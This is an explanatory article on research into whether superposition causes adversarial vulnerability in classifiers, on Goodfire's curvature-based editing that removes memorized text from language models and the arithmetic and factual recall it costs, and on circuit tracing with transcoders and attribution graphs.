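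This design lets the researchers recalculate the correct class after every attack. They count an attack as successful only if the network's predicted class changes and the correct class stays the same, which is difficult to check with photographs.

Stevinson and colleagues also derive the best attack. To move an input from a source class to a target class, the attacker should change each input number i in proportion to

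vᵢ · (w_target − w_source)

where vᵢ is the direction in which the network stores that number and each w is the direction from which it reads a class. In one of their examples, class 1 points along (1, 0) and class 2 along (0, 1). If class 3 points along (0.71, 0.71), the product for an attack from class 1 to class 2 is 0, so the attacker leaves class 3's inputs alone. If class 3 points along (0.71, −0.71) instead, the product is −1.41, so the attacker lowers its inputs, even though class 3 is neither the source nor the target.

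PGD attacks matched this prediction closely. The cosine similarity between the predicted and actual attacks, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. This is less impressive than it looks because the network is linear up to its final step, so the gradient PGD follows is already close to the formula. Attacks that don't use the network's gradients matched the prediction less well, with similarities of 0.79 and 0.55 for two methods at the largest size.

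A more informative experiment helps to answer Casper's worry about the number of features. The researchers forced one class to be perpendicular to all the others. Attacks between two overlapping classes then left the inputs of the perpendicular class unchanged, so overlap mattered, not just the number of features an attack could use.

When they gave every class its own dimension, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. They also varied the number of classes per dimension and measured how often the network answered correctly under attack. An independent team repeated the toy experiments in summer 2026, and the table shows both sets of results.

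| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions, original | 2 dimensions, replication | 5 dimensions, original | 5 dimensions, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

In every column, robustness falls as the classes become more crowded. But the number of classes increases along with the overlap, since going from one class per dimension to four turns a task with 2 classes into one with 8, or 5 into 20.

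To study transfer, the researchers varied how the groups of inputs occurred together and trained several models on each kind of data, with 7 classes in 2 dimensions. When the groups were independent, models arranged their classes differently and 18% of attacks transferred. When groups occurred in linked pairs, 32% transferred. When the groups followed a cycle, so that neighbouring classes tended to occur together, the models arranged their classes almost identically and 94% of attacks transferred. Because the researchers changed the data and transfer changed with it, superposition does more here than explain transfer after the fact.

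The replication confirmed the general pattern of these results, although some numbers differ because it trained for longer and used stronger attacks. It also qualifies two claims. In the smallest model, random changes that happened to fool the network had a similarity of 0.64 to the predicted attack, so part of the match between real and predicted attacks comes just from fooling the network. Stevinson and colleagues say features that often occur together are arranged to avoid interference, but in the replication such features often collapsed onto a shared direction when space was short. The replication did not cover image classifiers, where the evidence is weaker.

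### Image classifiers with a bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues created superposition in image classifiers by adding a narrow layer just before the output. In the revised paper, they compared how attacks affected the classes inside this layer with how the attacks changed the input, leaving out the source and target classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation rose from 0.16 when the layer had ten dimensions for the ten classes to 0.89 when it had only two, so the layer's arrangement predicted the attack better when the classes were more crowded.

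However, crowding made little difference to how often attacks worked. The classifier got 11.5% of attacked pictures right with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten. Stevinson and colleagues argue from these figures that the vulnerability isn't just a result of low capacity, because accuracy on blurred and noisy pictures did fall as the layer narrowed. But the figures are also evidence against superposition as the explanation, since giving every class its own dimension left the classifier almost as vulnerable. As a share of its accuracy on clean pictures, its accuracy on attacked ones was actually slightly lower with ten dimensions (15%) than with two (20%), although the first version of the paper had reported the opposite trend in a differently trained model. Other features in earlier layers may still overlap, so superposition could play a part there, but overlap between classes in the last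 layer is clearly not the main cause.

Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable. The first version of their paper also describes a network that does modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using features at right angles to one another. Attacks on this network still worked, because they disturbed the precise wave patterns it used to calculate.

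### Is it the data or the packing?

The two views differ on whether a network with unlimited room would be robust. If vulnerability comes from packing, such a network could learn everything useful in the data and be robust. If it comes from the data, the network would still learn fragile patterns because they help it predict labels. Each view has a clear example in its favour. The toy classifiers had no fragile patterns in their data and became vulnerable only when they had to pack classes together, while new networks trained on the mislabelled pictures learned something real about the classes.

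Both explanations can be true of the same network. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* combines them, proposing that adversarial training makes a model drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so reduces superposition. In its toy models, the dropped features had more interference on average than those the models kept. But those models follow Gorton and Lewis's setup, in which all features are equally common and equally important, so any differences in robustness probably come from how the model has packed the features. That makes the dropped features odd examples of fragile patterns in the data.

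Part of the difficulty is how Ilyas and colleagues define non-robust features. Nakkiran complained that every dataset has them under this definition, because for every robust feature one can construct a fragile one with the same values on all the real data. Whether a fragile feature matters then depends on which functions networks tend to learn, which is partly a fact about the networks themselves. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also questions whether non-robust features are useful.

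No one has yet run the direct test that Gorton and Lewis had no way to run, which is to reduce superposition in a real network without changing anything else. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that Stevinson and colleagues removed superposition by adding dimensions, which also changed the network's capacity. An easier test would be to repeat the fixed-rule experiment in their toy classifier, where any vulnerability must come from superposition. If a new network trained on attacked, mislabelled inputs could still classify clean ones, the result of Ilyas and colleagues would no longer be good evidence for fragile patterns in the data. If it couldn't, Gorton and Lewis would need a different explanation for that result.

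## What has Lewis's other Goodfire work found about memorization and circuits?

Lewis and colleagues at Goodfire found that they could stop a language model from reciting most of its memorized text by removing rarely used parts of a few weight matrices. The edit also damaged the model's arithmetic and its recall of facts. In a separate project, Lewis worked with researchers from four other organisations on tracing how language models reach particular answers. Neither project tests whether superposition causes adversarial examples, but the memorization study shares with the superposition work the idea that something can matter little on average over the data and still matter a lot on rare inputs.

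### Why memorized examples are sharp alone and flat on average

Language models can memorize long passages. Goodfire points out that Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from its opening words. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) use loss curvature to find where a model stores such text. Loss curvature is how sharply a model's loss rises when its weights move in a given direction. Near a minimum, moving the weights a small distance t in a direction with curvature c raises the loss by about ½ct².

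Earlier research had linked high curvature to memorization. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, by Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, proposed using the curvature around a training example to measure how far a network has memorized it. They varied the input instead of the weights, but the intuition is similar. A model that has memorized a passage word for word relies on precise settings, so a small disturbance stops it from reproducing the passage and sharply raises the loss.

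A direction in a model's weights that is used to memorize one example can have high curvature on that example but low curvature averaged over many. If a model trains on 1,000 examples and memorizes one of them using a direction that no other example needs, the curvature along that direction might be 50 for the memorized example and 0 for the other 999, which averages to 0.05. A direction that helps with grammar might have a curvature of 1 on every example, so its average is also 1. The memorization direction is then 50 times sharper than the grammar direction on the memorized example, but 20 times flatter on average. Merullo and colleagues therefore look for memorized text in the directions with the lowest average curvature.

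### How the edit works

Calculating all of this curvature directly would be impossible for a large model. A weight matrix with 4,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 40 million weights, and a table of the curvature for every pair of weights would have 1.6 quadrillion entries. Merullo and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC:

F ≈ G ⊗ A

F is the Fisher information matrix, which stands in for the average curvature. A is the average of aaᵀ, where a is the list of numbers going into the weight matrix, and G is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss at the matrix's output. The symbol ⊗ means that every entry of G multiplies a full copy of A. In the example, G and A together have only about 116 million entries. The researchers estimated both matrices by running about 20 million tokens (words or parts of words) of training text through the model.

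G and A each have perpendicular directions called eigenvectors. Each eigenvector has an eigenvalue, which measures how strong the gradients (for G) or inputs (for A) are along it. Pairing eigenvector uᵢ of G with eigenvector vⱼ of A gives one component of the weight matrix. This component takes the part of the input along vⱼ and produces output along uᵢ. Its curvature mass is the product of the two eigenvalues. The edit ranks the components by mass, keeps the top ones until their masses add up to a chosen share of the total, and sets the other components to zero.

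For example, if G has eigenvalues 4 and 1 and A has eigenvalues 3 and 1, the four pairs have masses of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. With a 60% threshold, the edit keeps only the first pair, whose mass is 12. With an 80% threshold, it keeps the first two. The choice doesn't depend on the size of the weights, so the edit can remove a large weight component if it is seldom used on the data.

Before editing anything, Merullo and colleagues checked that memorized text uses the flatter directions. They studied the MLP layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. These layers process each token separately. At the input to one of them, memorized text activated the flattest half of the directions 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the sharpest tenth 26% more strongly.

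### How much recitation the edit removes

The researchers edited two of the three MLP weight matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25, keeping 60% of the curvature mass. They then tested the model on two kinds of memorized text. For passages from Dolma, a collection of its training data, they gave the model 64 tokens and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. For famous historical quotes, they checked whether it produced the last 8 tokens.

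The researchers compared the edit with two alternatives. BalancedSubnet learns which weights to switch off, using passages to forget and ordinary text to preserve. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a weight matrix into components ranked by size, without using any data. The researchers removed the smallest components. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

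| Model and method | Exact recitation, Dolma | Exact recitation, quotes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| 7B, curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| 7B, SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| 7B, BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| 1B, unedited | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| 1B, curvature edit | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.53 |
| 1B, SVD | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.94 |
| 1B, BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.41 |

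The curvature edit did far better than BalancedSubnet on the quotes, which neither method had seen. BalancedSubnet is designed to remove the passages on its list, so this comparison favours a method that targets memorization in general. BalancedSubnet also often made the model write "measure measure measure" where it would have recited something, while the curvature edit usually left the text readable. Some memorized text survived, and the edited 7B model still continued the opening of the US Constitution correctly.

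These results support the idea that some parts of the weights are dispensable more strongly than the idea that curvature identifies those parts. At 7B, plain SVD, which requires no curvature calculation, did almost as well as the curvature edit and had slightly lower perplexity. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the large components of a weight matrix may line up with the directions of high curvature, but they didn't test this directly. At 1B, the curvature edit had a clearer advantage over SVD on the quotes, but BalancedSubnet had the lowest perplexity of the three, so the abstract's claim of lower perplexity holds only for the larger model.

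Image classifiers provide better evidence. The researchers trained a vision transformer on ImageNet after giving 10% of the pictures random labels, which the model could learn only by memorizing. After the edit, the model gave the memorized wrong label for 3.5% of these pictures, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, though a model trained without any wrong labels reached 77.2%. Editing with SVD instead removed as much memorization but recovered fewer true labels (58.9%) and raised accuracy on new pictures only to 67.8%.

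### What the language model loses

Merullo and colleagues also ran the edited 7B model on standard tests and compared its scores with those of the original.

| Kind of task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Maths | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one example, the edited model set up a maths problem correctly but got the final addition wrong. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has 4 times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both the original and the edited model worked out that Charleston has 80 sheep and Toulouse has 160, and both wrote down 20 + 80 + 160. The original model gave the correct total of 260, but the edited one gave 220.

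Some scores fell further than the ranges in the table, which cover only a selection of tests. On multi-step arithmetic, the model's score dropped from 29.2% to 11.6%, which is 40% of its original performance. BalancedSubnet did much less damage to maths and factual recall. On GSM8K, the set of word problems that includes the sheep problem, it lowered the score from 67.5% to 61.0%, while the curvature edit lowered it to 44.7%.

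The scores give good support to the claim that logic survives, but the paper's example of improved logic is poor. The model had to evaluate "False or not (True) and False", which is false. The edited model got the right answer by luck, after grouping the terms in the wrong order and wrongly evaluating "False or not (True)" as true.

The damage to factual recall depended on how common the facts were. The model's recall of countries' largest cities changed little, while its recall of companies' chief executives fell by 78%. This fits the averaging explanation, since many training examples use common facts and few use rare ones.

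Goodfire connects the study to AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's suggestion that models might work better with less knowledge and just a "cognitive core". The edit does separate some reasoning from recall, but a core made this way couldn't reliably add three numbers, so it would need at least a calculator.

### Does losing arithmetic mean that the sums were memorized?

Average curvature measures how much a direction matters across the data, so a precise calculation method that the model seldom uses can look as flat as a memorized passage. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they can only speculate about which explanation is right.

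*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Lewis co-wrote, describes such a method in Llama-3.1-8B. When asked, for example, which month comes six months after August, the model turned August into 8, added 6 to get 14, and converted 14 into February. It used the same 28 neurons in one layer to add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. When the researchers copied the internal result of a month question into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. This is hard to explain if the model had memorized each answer separately. Nobody has shown that OLMo-2 adds in the same way, or that the curvature edit would remove these neurons from Llama.

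Calculating curvature requires no labelled data, but Merullo and colleagues needed known memorized passages to choose which layers to edit. They do not claim to have erased memories completely, and they expect that further training could bring some back. Even without more training, starting the prompt at a different position raised the average length of exact recitation from 6.6 tokens to 13.3.

### Follow-ups in 2026

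An independent test partly supports the curvature account. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) used networks small enough to calculate each layer's Fisher matrix exactly instead of using K-FAC. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 plus 500 pictures of random noise with random labels. When they kept only the 45 sharpest directions in the first layer, accuracy stayed near its maximum on real photographs but fell below 30% on the noise pictures. In the last layer, no cut-off separated the photographs from the noise.

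The choice of data for calculating curvature also mattered. In a second experiment, 10% of the real photographs had wrong labels. The sharpest directions across the whole network favoured the true labels when the researchers calculated curvature on correctly labelled pictures only, but this separation broke down when they included the mislabelled ones. If language models behave similarly, a developer would have to identify the memorized examples and leave them out of the curvature calculation to get the cleanest edit. Bernstein and colleagues warn that the pattern may change in larger models.

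Other work suggests that editing only the MLP layers misses part of a model's memorization. Lewis's 2024 paper on memorized paragraphs had already pointed to an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reduced recitation in GPT-2-XL and two other models by removing redundant attention heads. It also notes that a badly damaged model will fail to recite anything, so a drop in recitation means little unless the model still works well. The curvature edit raised OLMo-2 7B's perplexity by 20%, which is a real loss of performance but far from a collapse.

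A more selective approach might avoid some of these losses. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, Zhang, Shang and Li (2026) correct a model's activations only when a probe detects signs of word-for-word recall. *CrispEdit* (2026) uses K-FAC for nearly the opposite purpose, confining new edits to low-curvature directions so that they don't damage a model's existing abilities. The losses in arithmetic and rare facts suggest that overwriting even those directions can do some damage.

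### Tracing an answer through a model

While the curvature study looks at what whole groups of weights do across many examples, *The Circuits Research Landscape* (August 2025) is about how a model handles individual prompts. In it, Lindsey and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind reproduced and extended a tracing method that Anthropic had introduced earlier that year. Lewis wrote the section on "model biology" with Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen.

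The method uses transcoders, which are like sparse autoencoders but use their few active features to approximate an MLP layer's output from its input. A cross-layer transcoder also lets each feature write directly to later layers. Researchers run a prompt through the model and record which features are active and how strongly each one affects the others and the output. The result is an attribution graph, with features as points and influences as lines between them.

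One example uses Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which help activate features that make the model answer "Austin". Another path runs directly from Dallas to Austin. The model therefore seems to work out the answer in two steps and recall a direct association at the same time.

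A graph like this is only a hypothesis until someone tests it by changing the features. Lin (2025) did this on a similar prompt in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*. Suppressing the Texas features changed the answer to "Albany", the capital of New York. Suppressing the features for "capital" made the model answer "Texas", and adding a California feature made it answer "Sacramento". Lin considers this strong evidence for the circuit, though not proof.

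### How GPT-2 picks a later year

Goodfire tested the method on a behavior that other researchers had already partly explained. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 tends to continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna and two co-authors found that certain neurons raise the probability of years after the starting year and lower that of earlier ones. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Lewis and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on the smallest GPT-2 and examined the most influential features.

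Many of the features were relevant, but they looked more like a collection of rules of thumb than a general comparison:

- One promoted years above about 15 and suppressed lower ones, largely regardless of the starting year.
- Another was active only for starting years from 6 to 14, and promoted years from just above 10 to about 30.
- A third affected the answer only when the starting year was exactly 11.
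- A fourth promoted even years after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task.

The transcoder let the team find these features without the laborious experiments of the 2023 study. But they chose the features using a single prompt, so a narrow feature for 11 may be one of many that each cover a different year. The features' effects on the answer also didn't always match the text that activated them most strongly, and Goodfire couldn't explain why.

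### What attribution graphs miss

Lewis, Hanna and Ameisen describe three limits they found particularly notable. One is that a graph covers a single prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Another is that graphs contain error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, and these are often so common that researchers can't follow the important paths.

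The third limit is that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures, because their training rewards them for preserving information but not the shape of the model's representation. Other researchers have found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, but attribution graphs of addition show features resembling entries in a lookup table.

A graph could miss a mechanism like the one Llama uses for addition. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains that the model represents a number by its position on several circles, one for each remainder. To add 6 and 8, it works out that the sum leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2, and 4 when divided by 5 or 10. Together with larger circles, these remainders identify 14. The researchers could change the model's answers by moving its activations around these circles, but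 they had to make the circles about ten times their natural size, so the account is probably incomplete. They also say they wouldn't have found the mechanism without earlier research on how models represent numbers.

This weakens one argument for treating arithmetic as memorization. Goodfire's summary of the curvature study supports that view by citing earlier work that found features for adding specific ranges of numbers. If transcoders can break a general method into pieces that look like entries in a lookup table, such features are poor evidence that the model itself uses one.

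New tools have since filled some gaps. The original transcoders imitated only MLP layers, so the graphs didn't explain why attention heads moved information from one token to another. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, could generate graphs with attention features for Qwen3-1.7B, using a method from the research group OpenMOSS. They also released a viewer for a model that OpenAI had trained to have mostly zero weights. Researchers may be able to read some circuits directly from this model instead of from a transcoder's imitation.
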